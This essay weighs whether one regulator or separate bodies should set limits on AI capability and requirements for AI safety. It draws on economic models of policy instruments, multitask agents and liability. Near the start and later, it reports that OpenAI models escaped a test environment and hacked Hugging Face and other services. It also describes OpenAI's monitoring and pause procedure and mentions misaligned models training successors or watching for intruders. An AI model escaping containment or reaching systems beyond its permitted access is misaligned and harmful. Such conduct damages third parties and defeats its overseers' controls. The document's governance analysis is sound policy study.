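# Joint versus Separate Governance of AI Capability and Safety Controls

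## What the two kinds of control are, and what it means to set them together

Governments and AI companies have two broad ways of limiting the danger from advanced AI. They can limit how capable AI systems become, or how fast their capabilities grow. They can also require work that makes a system of any given capability less likely to do harm, such as testing, monitoring and tighter security. One body could decide on both kinds of control, or separate bodies could each take charge of one. This choice became a practical one in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, both delayed training runs. In September of that year, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord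 sets no limit on speed.

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a decision that involved both kinds of control. Its next model, Astra, was still in development, and preliminary tests suggested that it might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four other services. OpenAI's safeguards were unfinished, since its monitoring did not yet cover every run in which a model could use software tools.

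A limit on capability, applied at that moment, would make OpenAI stop the training run, shrink it or start it later. A safety requirement would make OpenAI cut the model's working environment off from the internet, monitor how the model uses its tools and halt anything suspicious. Training could continue as fast as that work allowed.

OpenAI used both kinds of control. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Meanwhile it extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on its more capable models, which took computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the amount being monitored.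 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The pause gave engineers time to build the safeguards, which used up chips and delayed research. So a safety requirement usually slows a developer down a little, and a pause may do little for safety if nobody uses the time.

### Three examples of each

A **capability control** limits how capable a developer's AI systems may become, or how fast. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives three examples. The most drastic is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute (chips and the power to run them) to serve outside customers with existing models. A milder version would reserve a minimum share of compute for customers, say 70 percent, leaving less for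 research. The third is a lag, under which developers could use AI models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

Limits on compute shares bite less hard than one might guess. In Gan's numerical scenario a developer's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute in research only doubles the speed of research. At full speed, with half of all compute in capability research, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the share in capability research is instead a constant $x$, the time $T$ in months follows from

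$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{0.5/x}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right).$$

Cutting the share of compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent gives 22.1 months. This adds only about four months of delay, because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips. The inputs are assumptions, as Gan says.

A **safety control** is a requirement to reduce the risk of systems at a given capability. Monitoring and isolation like those OpenAI introduced are safety controls if a regulator or a company rule makes them compulsory. Mandatory testing is another example. One proposed US framework would have CAISI, the federal government's AI evaluator, examine each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that CAISI could not block a release and that the developer could ship if the evaluation ran late. A third example is a minimum share of resources for safety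 research. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023, and Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both as precedents.

### Measures that are hard to classify

Some measures, most commonly compute thresholds, look like one kind of control but work like the other. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$, a figure that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses alongside the companies' own capability thresholds. Neither threshold limits how much compute a developer can use. SB 1047's threshold would only have determined which developers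 had to file a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and those developers could still have trained models of any size.

It could still affect capability marginally. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that companies may adjust their accounting of compute to stay just under the regulatory threshold. They also doubt that training compute is a good measure of danger. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, because much of its strength came from the computing it did while answering.

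A pause until tests pass is a true hybrid, because it stops development, as a capability control does, and safety work ends it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal version in November 2026. The government would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment (how far a model behaves as people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei's proposal is a conditional rule, the main tool of those who want separate bodies bound by common terms.

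Whether a minimum share for safety research slows the frontier depends on where the compute comes from. Gan's allocation paper notes that every capability still arrives on its original date if the compute comes from customers. Taking it from capability research does slow the frontier. The AI Futures Project pairs a 25 percent safety minimum with the 70 percent customer minimum, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Under the formula above, that share stretches 18 months to about 33.

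Safety research can advance capability too. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent safety share would yield as much capability progress as another 5 percent of compute in capability research, in which case the formula gives only about 28 months. The group thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, since the company knows more than the regulator and most projects mix the two. It proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used the share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results.

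Finally, a risk ceiling caps the chance of catastrophe that a developer may run each month, for example at 1 percent, the figure the AI Futures Project uses. The ceiling doesn't specify a capability level or a safeguard. In Gan's model (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026), when the ceiling binds, the developer slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute into safety research, so both controls tighten at once. The drawback is that someone must estimate the risk itself, whereas a compute share only requires auditors to see what the chips are doing.

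A rough way to sort most of these is to ask whether the developer could comply by doing more safety work, without giving up any capability or time. It could do so under SB 1047, apart from the delay that the work itself causes, but not under a flat pause. Under a pause until tests pass, the developer must wait, but its safety work determines how long.

### Why developers do not settle the matter themselves

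Outsiders have a stake in these decisions because of **externalities**, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that prices then fail to reflect the full cost, which is one of the main reasons governments intervene in an economy. Hugging Face bore a cost of OpenAI's experiments but had no say in them.

Other harms of this sort are already familiar. The price of an AI image tool leaves out the harm to people whose faces appear in the intimate images it generates, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a typical market failure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the exposure of private data, misinformation that AI makes cheap to produce, and catastrophic risks such as loss of control over AI systems. Courts could in principle make developers pay for some of these harms.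 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay damages, but considers liability unlikely when harm arises from many AI systems interacting and nobody can trace the cause.

Speed produces an externality of its own. Suppose three companies race and a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three. In Gan's racing model, each company then counts only a third of the danger that its extra speed adds. Gan calls the uncounted part the hazard externality, which does not include harm to anyone outside the race. Missing safeguards also put outsiders at risk, and the size of that risk depends on how capable the system is. Economists would call the two externalities coupled, and the argument for joint control starts from this coupling.

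### Instruments, bodies and objectives

**Joint setting** means that one decision-maker chooses both controls and answers for the combined result. Under **separate setting**, different teams or regulators choose them, each under its own mandate. Debates about which is better often run together three questions:

- How many policy instruments are there? An instrument is a single lever that a regulator can set, such as a tax, a cap or a minimum standard.
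- How many bodies set them?
- Do those bodies, or the parts of a single body, pursue the same objective?

The answers can vary independently. In the table below, both entries in the first row follow proposals by the AI Futures Project, and the entry on training runs follows OpenAI's practice. The other entries are invented.

| Who decides, and for what | One instrument | Two instruments |
|---|---|---|
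| One body, one objective | A government caps the catastrophic risk each developer may run per month | A government sets minimum compute shares for customers and for safety research, both to reduce catastrophic risk |
| One body, two objectives | A regulator sets the length of a pause and must both reduce risk and preserve a lead over a rival country | An agency caps training compute and orders tests, and must both protect the public and promote the industry |
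| Several bodies, one objective | Safety, security and research teams share the duty to halt a training run after a suspected breach | One agency caps training compute and another orders tests, under a single legal limit on risk |
| Several bodies, different objectives | A trade ministry and a safety agency must both approve a training licence | A trade ministry caps training compute to protect industry, and a safety agency orders tests to prevent accidents |

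Much confusion comes from treating the number of controls and the number of regulators as the same question. Showing that capability and safety need two separate controls does not establish that they need two regulators, because one regulator can hold both. Knowing how many regulators there are is also not enough to predict how they will behave. Two agencies under a single limit on risk may act much like one. An agency with two missions may have the same conflict internally that two rival agencies would have in public.

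### Inside a company and between regulators

The question comes up at two levels. Inside a developer, some teams train models, others secure and test them, and someone must be able to stop a run. At OpenAI, a high-priority alert from the monitoring system goes to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These teams all answer to one management, which can trade speed against safety across the whole firm.

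Public regulators may have no common superior short of a head of government or a legislature, so a disagreement between them can last much longer. They also deal with what a company's rivals do, which its own management cannot settle. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's racing model, when one company adopts the pace that would suit all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. A developer could therefore have an excellent internal arrangement for setting both controls and still go faster than the public would choose. OpenAI accepts the general point in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which states that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation.

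### Three positions and two disputes of fact

Supporters of joint control hold that one body should set both controls, because the right level of each depends on the other. Supporters of separate control want each control to have its own body and mandate, so that neither goal gives way to the other. A third group would keep the bodies separate but bind them to shared rules, under which a developer may increase capability only when stated safeguards are in place.

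Much of the disagreement is factual. One dispute is whether safety rules work when the pace of development is not controlled. If they do, a safety regulator can do its job without authority over speed, and separating the two kinds of control does little harm. The companies disagreed about this in August 2026. OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would need no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later Anthropic delayed its own training. Gan expects the White House accord to leave the race as fast as before, because each company still gains as much from speeding up, though audits could lower the risk by raising safety effort. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that each choose a speed, describes more varied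 results. Under some conditions both firms race forever, but in another pattern the leader runs a certain distance ahead of what is safe and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up.

The other dispute is whether a body with two missions neglects one of them. Those who worry about this would accept less coordination to avoid it. A recent American example of a body with two missions is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that its head, Jay Clayton, said in one appearance that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that it should inform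 itself while "not holding people back". The force can only make recommendations, so it has not yet had to choose between its two missions.

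## The case for one body setting both controls

The case for joint control rests on **coupled externalities**, which are two externalities where changing one alters the size of the other or the cost of correcting it. A regulator who sets one control without considering the other will therefore tend to set it at the wrong level.

### How capability and safety affect each other

Capability research and safety work compete for the same chips and people. The computing power that OpenAI used for extra monitoring in August 2026, for example, could have gone into training. Engineers who can build a secure environment for a model to work in can usually build the environments in which models learn new skills. So a stricter safety rule leaves fewer chips and engineers for capability research, while a cap on capability frees some of them for safety work.

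Safety work reduces the harm that each unit of capability does. Disconnecting a model's working environment from the internet makes the model much less dangerous if it can break into servers, but prevents almost no harm if it cannot hack anything. Tightening either a capability cap or a safety rule therefore reduces the benefit of the other.

Finally, some safety research raises capability. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also easier to sell and more useful for research. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right about how much capability its safety share would bring, a safety regulator who orders more safety research also speeds up capability progress a little, and whoever controls capability has to tighten the cap to compensate. Safety research also slows capability progress by competing for chips and staff, and it isn't obvious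 which effect is larger.

### A worked example

The example below is invented. Its numbers have no empirical basis and serve only to show how the coupling works. Let $x$ be a developer's level of capability and $s$ its safety effort, with

$$\text{profit} = 14x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - 0.2xs, \qquad \text{harm to outsiders} = 8x - 0.7xs.$$

The developer earns 14 for each unit of capability, and its costs rise faster and faster as it adds capability or safety. The term $0.2xs$ stands for the competition over chips and staff, minus whatever capability the safety work gives back. Without safety effort each unit of capability does 8 of harm, and each unit of safety effort takes 0.7 off that figure. Welfare is profit minus harm:

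$$W = 6x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 + 0.5xs.$$

| Regulation | Capability $x$ | Safety $s$ | Profit | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 98 | 112 | −14 |
| Best safety requirement alone | 12.6 | 6.9 | 55.5 | 39.7 | 15.8 |
| Best capability cap alone | 6 | 0 | 66 | 48 | 18 |
| Both, set together | 8 | 4 | 65.6 | 41.6 | 24 |
| A tax on $x$ and a subsidy on $s$, each set as if the other did not exist | 4.2 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | −4.9 |

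An unregulated developer does no safety work, since safety costs it money and benefits only outsiders, and it raises capability to $x = 14$. If a regulator can only require a level of safety $s$, the developer chooses $x = 14 - 0.2s$. Welfare is then $-14 + 8.6s - 0.62s^2$, which peaks at about 15.8. If the regulator can only cap capability, safety stays at zero and welfare is $6x - x^2/2$, which peaks at 18.

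A regulator that controls both capability $x$ and safety effort $s$ wants $x = 6 + 0.5s$ and $s = 0.5x$, which together give $x = 8$ and $s = 4$. The regulator allows more capability than the best cap alone would, because safeguards make capability less harmful. It also requires less safety effort than the best safety rule alone would, because there is less capability to safeguard.

The regulator could reach the same point with a tax and a subsidy. It would tax each unit of capability at the harm that unit does once safeguards are in place, which is $8 - 0.7 \times 4 = 5.2$, and subsidize each unit of safety effort at $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$. Both only move money between the developer and the state, so they cancel out in the welfare calculation.

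Now suppose two regulators set these prices, each starting from the unregulated world. The first sees 8 of harm per unit of capability and sets a tax of 8. The second sees 14 units of capability that need protection and sets a subsidy of $0.7 \times 14 = 9.8$. Either price alone would work fairly well, with welfare of 18 under the tax and about 15.7 under the subsidy. Together they give −4.9, which is still better than no regulation. Harm is very low, but the developer has spent nearly everything it earns on protecting a system with little capability left.

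### How many instruments, and how many bodies

Advocates of joint control can cite **Tinbergen's rule**, a classic rule of economic policy, although it supports less than it may seem to. The rule is that a government trying to hit several targets at once needs as many independent instruments as it has targets. Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, derived it in the 1950s by treating policy as a system of equations and comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

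In the example there are two equations, one for each choice the developer makes. With a tax $t$ on capability and a subsidy $z$ on safety effort, the developer settles where

$$x + 0.2s = 14 - t, \qquad 0.2x + s = z.$$

A government that wants $x = 8$ and $s = 4$ has two targets, so it needs two instruments, set at $t = 5.2$ and $z = 5.6$. With the tax alone, it could bring capability down to 8 by setting $t = 6$, but safety effort would stay at zero.

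Two instruments let a government choose capability and safety separately only if they are independent. A tax on AI chips and a tax on electricity for data centres are not, because both mainly raise the price of compute. Economists have similarly argued that fiscal and monetary policy cannot deliver full employment and stable prices at once, because both work largely through total spending.

The two equations do not depend on who chooses $t$ and $z$. The developer would react to the same values in the same way whether one ministry set both or two agencies set one each. So Tinbergen's rule is a good reason to have both a capability control and a safety control, but not a reason to put them in one office. Tinbergen wrote elsewhere that the range of aims influences the range of means a government needs, and he treated it as normal for various institutions to design policy.

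Later economists asked which institution should hold which instrument, and called this the assignment problem. Kydland (1976), in *Decentralized Stabilization Policies*, argued that the usual approach of pairing each instrument with a target was unrealistic. In his view, policymakers all care about the same targets but weight them differently because of political pressures. He modelled the monetary and fiscal authorities as players in a game that unfolds over time. The game has as many instruments as Tinbergen's problem, but the outcome now depends on what each authority wants.

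In the example, the weights regulators put on harm can matter a lot. Suppose the capability regulator counts harm at half its true value and the safety regulator counts it at one and a half times, so their average is right. The capability regulator allows too much capability, and the safety regulator responds by demanding more protection. They settle at about $x = 11.5$ and $s = 9.7$, with welfare of 11.5. A single regulator with the average of their views would reach welfare of 24.

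### Whether two offices cause the loss

The fairest test of the argument for joint control keeps two separate regulators but removes their other disadvantages. Suppose one regulator sets the cap and the other sets the safety requirement, both try to maximise total welfare, and each can see what the other has done. The first sets a cap of 6. The second responds with a safety requirement of 3, the first relaxes the cap to 7.5, and the second raises the requirement to 3.75. They converge on $x = 8$, $s = 4$, the same levels a single regulator would have chosen, so in this case separation only causes a short delay.

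A moderately narrow mandate reduces welfare by a tolerable amount in this example. If the safety regulator counts the harm it prevents and the direct cost of safety work but ignores the capability that its rules displace, it requires $s = 0.7x$ when it should require $0.5x$. If the capability regulator still considers every effect on welfare, welfare falls from 24 to about 21.7, which is better than either control could achieve alone. With a mandate to minimise harm whatever the cost, the safety regulator would raise safety effort to 11.4, where harm disappears, and welfare would be only 3.3, nearly as bad as under ignorance.

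Old information can also do damage when regulators work through prices. Suppose the two regulators who produced −4.9 each reset their price every year using last year's figures. The capability regulator sees a lot of safety effort and cuts the tax to 1.7. In the same year, the safety regulator sees little capability left to protect and cuts the subsidy to 2.9. Capability rises to 12.2 and safety effort falls to 0.5, so both regulators raise their prices sharply the following year. The swings shrink, but welfare takes six revisions to exceed the 18 that a cap alone would have given. The regulators could solve this by telling each other their plans in advance or by merging.

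Merging would not help if the merged office misunderstood how the controls interact. Suppose it believes that safety research adds as much capability as it removes, so that the $0.2xs$ term drops out. It would then choose $x = 11.8$ and $s = 8.2$. If the term does apply, welfare is 15.9, which is lower than under a capability cap with no safety rule.

The losses in the example come from ignorance and narrow mandates, which a single office can also have. The case for a single body therefore also depends on people in one organisation being more likely to share information and weigh both effects. That is plausible, since one head can order two departments to use the same estimates, but the algebra can't establish how organisations behave. The example also has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure of a race, which might make a safety requirement alone perform worse than it does here.

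### Taxes, limits, or one of each

A body that holds both controls must still decide what form they take. It can set a price, as a tax does, or fix a quantity, as a cap or a minimum standard does. In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed how to choose for a single pollutant when only the firm knows its own costs. A tax is better when the benefit of further clean-up changes slowly compared with its cost, and a quota is better when the benefit changes quickly, because then a mistake about the quantity does more damage.

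*Prices vs quantities with multiple pollutants* (Ambec and Coria, 2013) extended this to a firm that emits two pollutants and can reduce both. Cutting one pollutant can change the cost of cutting the other. Catalytic converters remove nitrogen oxides and organic compounds at the same time, so those cuts are complements. Scrubbers in power stations neutralise acids but use energy, so the plant burns more coal and emits more carbon dioxide. This makes cuts in acids and carbon dioxide substitutes.

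In the working-paper version, Ambec and Coria (2011) write the cost of cutting the two pollutants by $q_1$ and $q_2$ as

$$C = \tfrac{m}{2}q_1^2 + \tfrac{m}{2}q_2^2 + \omega q_1 q_2 + \theta(q_1 + q_2).$$

The regulator knows $m$, which measures how fast costs rise, and $\omega$, which is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. Only the firm knows $\theta$. Each pollutant does separate damage, and the benefit of cutting it further falls at rate $b$. The regulator can tax both pollutants, put quotas on both, or tax one and put a quota on the other.

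For substitutes, a mixture of one quota and one tax is never best. Quotas on both are best if $b$ is greater than $m + \omega$, and taxes on both are best if $b$ is smaller. For complements, the mixture is best when $b$ is a little below $m$. For example, with $m = 1$ and $\omega = -0.2$, quotas on both are best under the formula when $b$ is above 1, taxes on both when $b$ is below about 0.71, and one of each in between.

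A regulator can do better by taxing one pollutant and setting a quota on the other than by taxing both, even though the two pollutants are identical. Under two taxes, the firm adjusts both, and cutting one makes cutting the other cheaper. If costs turn out lower than the regulator expected, the firm therefore cuts too much of both. A quota on one pollutant prevents this while leaving the firm some freedom with the other.

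The idea can be applied to AI by replacing the two pollutants with giving up capability and adding safety effort. In the worked example, the two are complements on the cost side, because each unit of capability the developer gives up makes safety work cheaper. That would be a reason to consider combining a tax on capability with a fixed safety minimum. But if safety research raises capability by more than it displaces, extra safety work makes it more expensive to hold capability down. The two are then substitutes, and combining a tax with a minimum loses its advantage. So even a regulator that sets only one of the controls needs to know about the other to choose the right tool.

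At present the regulator may not know which case it is in. Ambec and Coria find that any of the three policies can be best under this uncertainty. With $m = 1$ and an even chance that $\omega$ is 0.2 or −0.2, the mixture is best when $b$ is between roughly 0.86 and 1.

Their result does not settle the choice for AI, mainly because their model links the two pollutants only through the firm's costs. In AI, capability and safeguards are also linked through harm, since safeguards change how much damage a given capability does. They also assume a single regulator. They note that two regulators who failed to coordinate could add further inefficiency, but they do not model that case. In *Policy spillovers in the regulation of multiple pollutants* (Ambec and Coria, 2018), they returned to how rules on one pollutant affect another.

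### Why liability needs testing beside it

Some economists would rather have courts than regulators deal with harm from AI. If developers must pay for all the damage they do, they have an incentive to choose the right capability and precautions themselves, so no regulator needs to set either control. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines when this works.

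In this model, a developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on outsiders are more uncertain. The developer can release it to everyone at once, or test it on a few users, measure the harm, and then decide. The developer suffers only as much of the harm as any one household does, so in a population of $N$ households it ignores the harm to all the others. If $u$ is the algorithm's usefulness, the developer will release a tested algorithm whenever its measured harm is below $u$, while the public interest requires harm below $u/(N+1)$. An unregulated developer also skips some tests that would be worth doing.

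Neither control is enough here by itself. A ceiling on novelty leaves the developer free to test too little and release too much. If a regulator instead controls release, the developer still makes its algorithm too novel, because it gains more from novelty than society does. The two choices depend on each other, much as in the worked example. Guerreiro and colleagues even construct a case in which the best level of novelty is higher than an unregulated developer would choose, because careful testing and the withdrawal of harmful products make more novelty worth the risk.

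Full liability solves all of this in the model, because the developer bears the whole harm. But companies have limited liability. Suppose an untested system would earn \$1 billion and has a 1 percent chance of doing \$200 billion of damage. The expected damage is \$2 billion, so nobody should release it. But a developer that can lose no more than its revenue expects to pay only \$10 million, so it releases the system anyway.

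Mandatory testing corrects a developer's incentives by revealing the damage before release, so that releasing the product is no longer a gamble. A developer that would owe its entire revenue then gains nothing by releasing a harmful product, and because it also suffers a little from the harm, it withdraws the product. Expecting this, it chooses the right level of novelty from the start. Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing plus capped liability reaches the social optimum whenever testing is worthwhile. For low-risk algorithms it is not, because it only delays a useful product.

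This depends heavily on the test revealing everything. In the revised paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that some uncertainty remains after the test, and that developers are more optimistic than society in ways a regulator cannot observe. Capped liability then fails both before and after the test. A tax on expected harm also has trouble, because the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. In the earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) add that with capped liability, such a tax would generally lead developers to test on too many people.

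Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend that a regulator decide how many users may take part in a test, then approve or forbid wider release based on the results. This reaches the optimum without anyone having to know what developers believe. As a real case of limited release, they cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Neither version of the paper has been peer reviewed.

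Control over release fails in the 2023 model and succeeds in the 2026 one, but the two models cover different decisions. In the 2023 model, the developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and requiring approval at the end does not stop it from choosing badly. In the 2026 model, the algorithm already exists and the only question is who may use it. A safety regulator that controls testing and release may therefore do very well once capability is settled, but someone still has to settle it, and that could be a second office. Even the 2023 combination of testing and damages suits two institutions, since a regulator would order the tests and courts would award the damages.

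### Regulating the company, or regulating at one point

Advocates of more unified AI regulation usually complain that divided rules miss the real danger or interfere with each other. They rarely argue from coupled externalities.

From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3* makes the second complaint, in response to President Biden's executive order on AI. It compares the order with American environmental law, under which each federal agency has its own procedures, exemptions and staff for reviewing projects, and federal, state and local authorities overlap on air quality. It says the results include delays to the solar panels and wind turbines that environmentalists want. Many companies are involved in bringing AI to users, from chip makers and data suppliers to those that train, adapt and distribute models. Rules at every stage would make firms pay repeatedly for the same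 protection, which large firms can afford more easily than new ones.

Its proposed remedy is a "single point of intervention" at fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer adapts a trained model for a particular use. All regulators would, as far as possible, apply their policies there, just before the product reaches users. Several regulators could still disagree about what to require at that stage, because the proposal does not put one agency in charge. It would also leave capability largely uncontrolled, because most of a model's capability comes from earlier training. And it would do little about accidents during development, such as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, where rules about distribution to users do not apply.

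Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover the developer as a whole, an approach they call entity-based regulation. The rules would apply to any company that spent more than, for example, \$1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The regulator would look at everything risky that the company does, including how it trains and tests models, guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its systems internally.

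Their main reason is that many dangers do not come from any one model alone. A company might have one model that acts with great skill but knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, yet the two could be dangerous together. A company might also spread a fault through everything it builds by using a misaligned model to train its successors or watch for intruders. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write, because safety depends on the systems and processes around the model.

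Some proponents of a single body compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not become riskier when its maker runs into trouble. These proponents also expect technical expertise in government to stay scarce, and would concentrate it on the five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI.

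This is probably the best practical argument for looking at capability and safety together. A supervisor who sees a company's training plans, compute and safeguards at the same time has the information that the two regulators in the worked example lacked. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about what the law should cover, and their scheme doesn't require a single agency. Several agencies could supervise the same company and share what they learn, much as American banks commonly answer to more than one federal regulator.

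## The case for separate bodies

The worked example assumed that a regulator holding both controls would weigh profit and harm properly. Supporters of separate bodies doubt that a real regulator would keep doing so. Their usual worry is the **dual mandate**, a legal duty on one agency to pursue two goals that can conflict, such as promoting an industry and policing its safety. Critics have raised this concern about regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation. Economists have described several ways such an agency could come to neglect one goal, and some advantages separation would have even if the agency neglected neither. They mostly studied employees, ministries and utilities, so each result needs checking before anyone applies it to AI.

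### Effort goes where results show

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers under such a plan to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. One teacher in South Carolina even gave her geography classes the test answers.

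In a simple version of their model, the employee divides effort between two tasks and cares only about the total effort, not how it is split. Pay is $\beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured results and $\beta$ is a fixed wage. The employee therefore works on whichever task pays more. If nobody can measure the second task, $\alpha_2$ has to be zero, and any positive $\alpha_1$ then draws all the effort to the first. The employer can respond by paying only the fixed wage, if the employee will still do a reasonable amount of work, or by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer who splits the job should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first person.

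Gains in AI capability are easier to observe than gains in safety. A released model has a public release date, benchmark results and revenue. An avoided accident leaves no such record, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a more careless regulator. Suppose, for illustration, that careful officials reduce the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 percent to 2 percent. An observer who initially thinks careful and careless officials equally likely should, after ten years without an accident, be only about 55 percent confident that the officials were careful. An agency responsible for both the pace of development and safety will therefore get most of its credit for pace.

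Splitting the job is only one of the two remedies. The other is to weaken financial incentives, which a joint office could do by paying its staff flat salaries and no longer tying its budget to releases. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, expects governments to use weak financial incentives because many of their goals are hard to measure. Splitting the job also requires that the tasks can be separated. Different teachers can cover basic skills and higher-level thinking at different times of day, but a single test of an AI model often provides evidence about both its capabilities and the safeguards it needs.

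Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an employer should restrict outside activities most severely where it can't measure performance in the main job well. For a safety office, that would mean strict rules against staff working for developers on the side.

### One mission and one record

Flat salaries do not remove ambition. Officials also work for promotion, re-election or a later job in industry, and Tirole shows how this can narrow their attention. Suppose an official's result is $x = \theta e$, where $\theta$ is ability and $e$ is effort, and future employers see only $x$. If they expect effort $\hat e$, they estimate ability as $x/\hat e$ and pay accordingly. With average ability $\bar\theta$, an official who makes effort $e$ can expect a later wage of $\bar\theta e/\hat e$. Let $g(e)$ be the personal cost of effort and $\delta$ the weight the official gives to the future. The official works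 until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, and if employers' expectations are correct this gives

$$e\,g'(e) = \delta\bar\theta.$$

In another equilibrium, employers expect no effort, learn nothing from the result and ignore it. The official then has no reason to try, which confirms the employers' low expectations.

When officials have two tasks, the same logic can lead them to neglect one. Officials work on the task that employers watch, and employers watch that task because officials put their effort into it. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose examples include diplomats with little interest in embassy security and power engineers who think harder about efficient generation than about conservation. A balanced mission can also be an equilibrium, but in one of Tirole's examples a slight personal preference for either task eliminates it.

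*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) presents a theory of government agencies in which officials have weaker incentives when they pursue several missions than when they specialise. The damage is worse when outsiders do not know which mission the agency is really pursuing. Tirole attributes this to outsiders giving neither full credit for success nor full blame for failure. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy. A joint AI office could excuse an accident by pointing to the growth it had allowed, or excuse slow growth by pointing to the accidents it had prevented, whereas an agency responsible only for safety would have only its safety record to defend.

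All this depends on people outside the agency being able to interpret that record. Even if an AI safety agency had a clear mission, observers could learn almost nothing from ten years without an incident. They may then judge it by what they can count, such as finished evaluations, whether or not those evaluations would catch a dangerous model. Tirole also describes a case in which a double mission works: if officials can demonstrate ability only by succeeding at both tasks, they gain nothing by neglecting one. A joint office might meet this condition if the legislature could measure harm well.

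### Two advocates instead of one investigator

A government deciding whether to tighten, loosen or keep its limits on a developer needs evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it may do better to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. Tirole's earlier lecture contains a version of the argument simple enough to work through with numbers.

In a simple hypothetical example, a search for evidence on one side costs the searcher \$24,000 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The government tightens the limits if it has evidence only for tightening, and loosens them if it has evidence only for loosening. If it has evidence for both or for neither, it leaves them unchanged. The government can pay searchers only according to its decision, because nobody can specify in advance what good evidence will look like.

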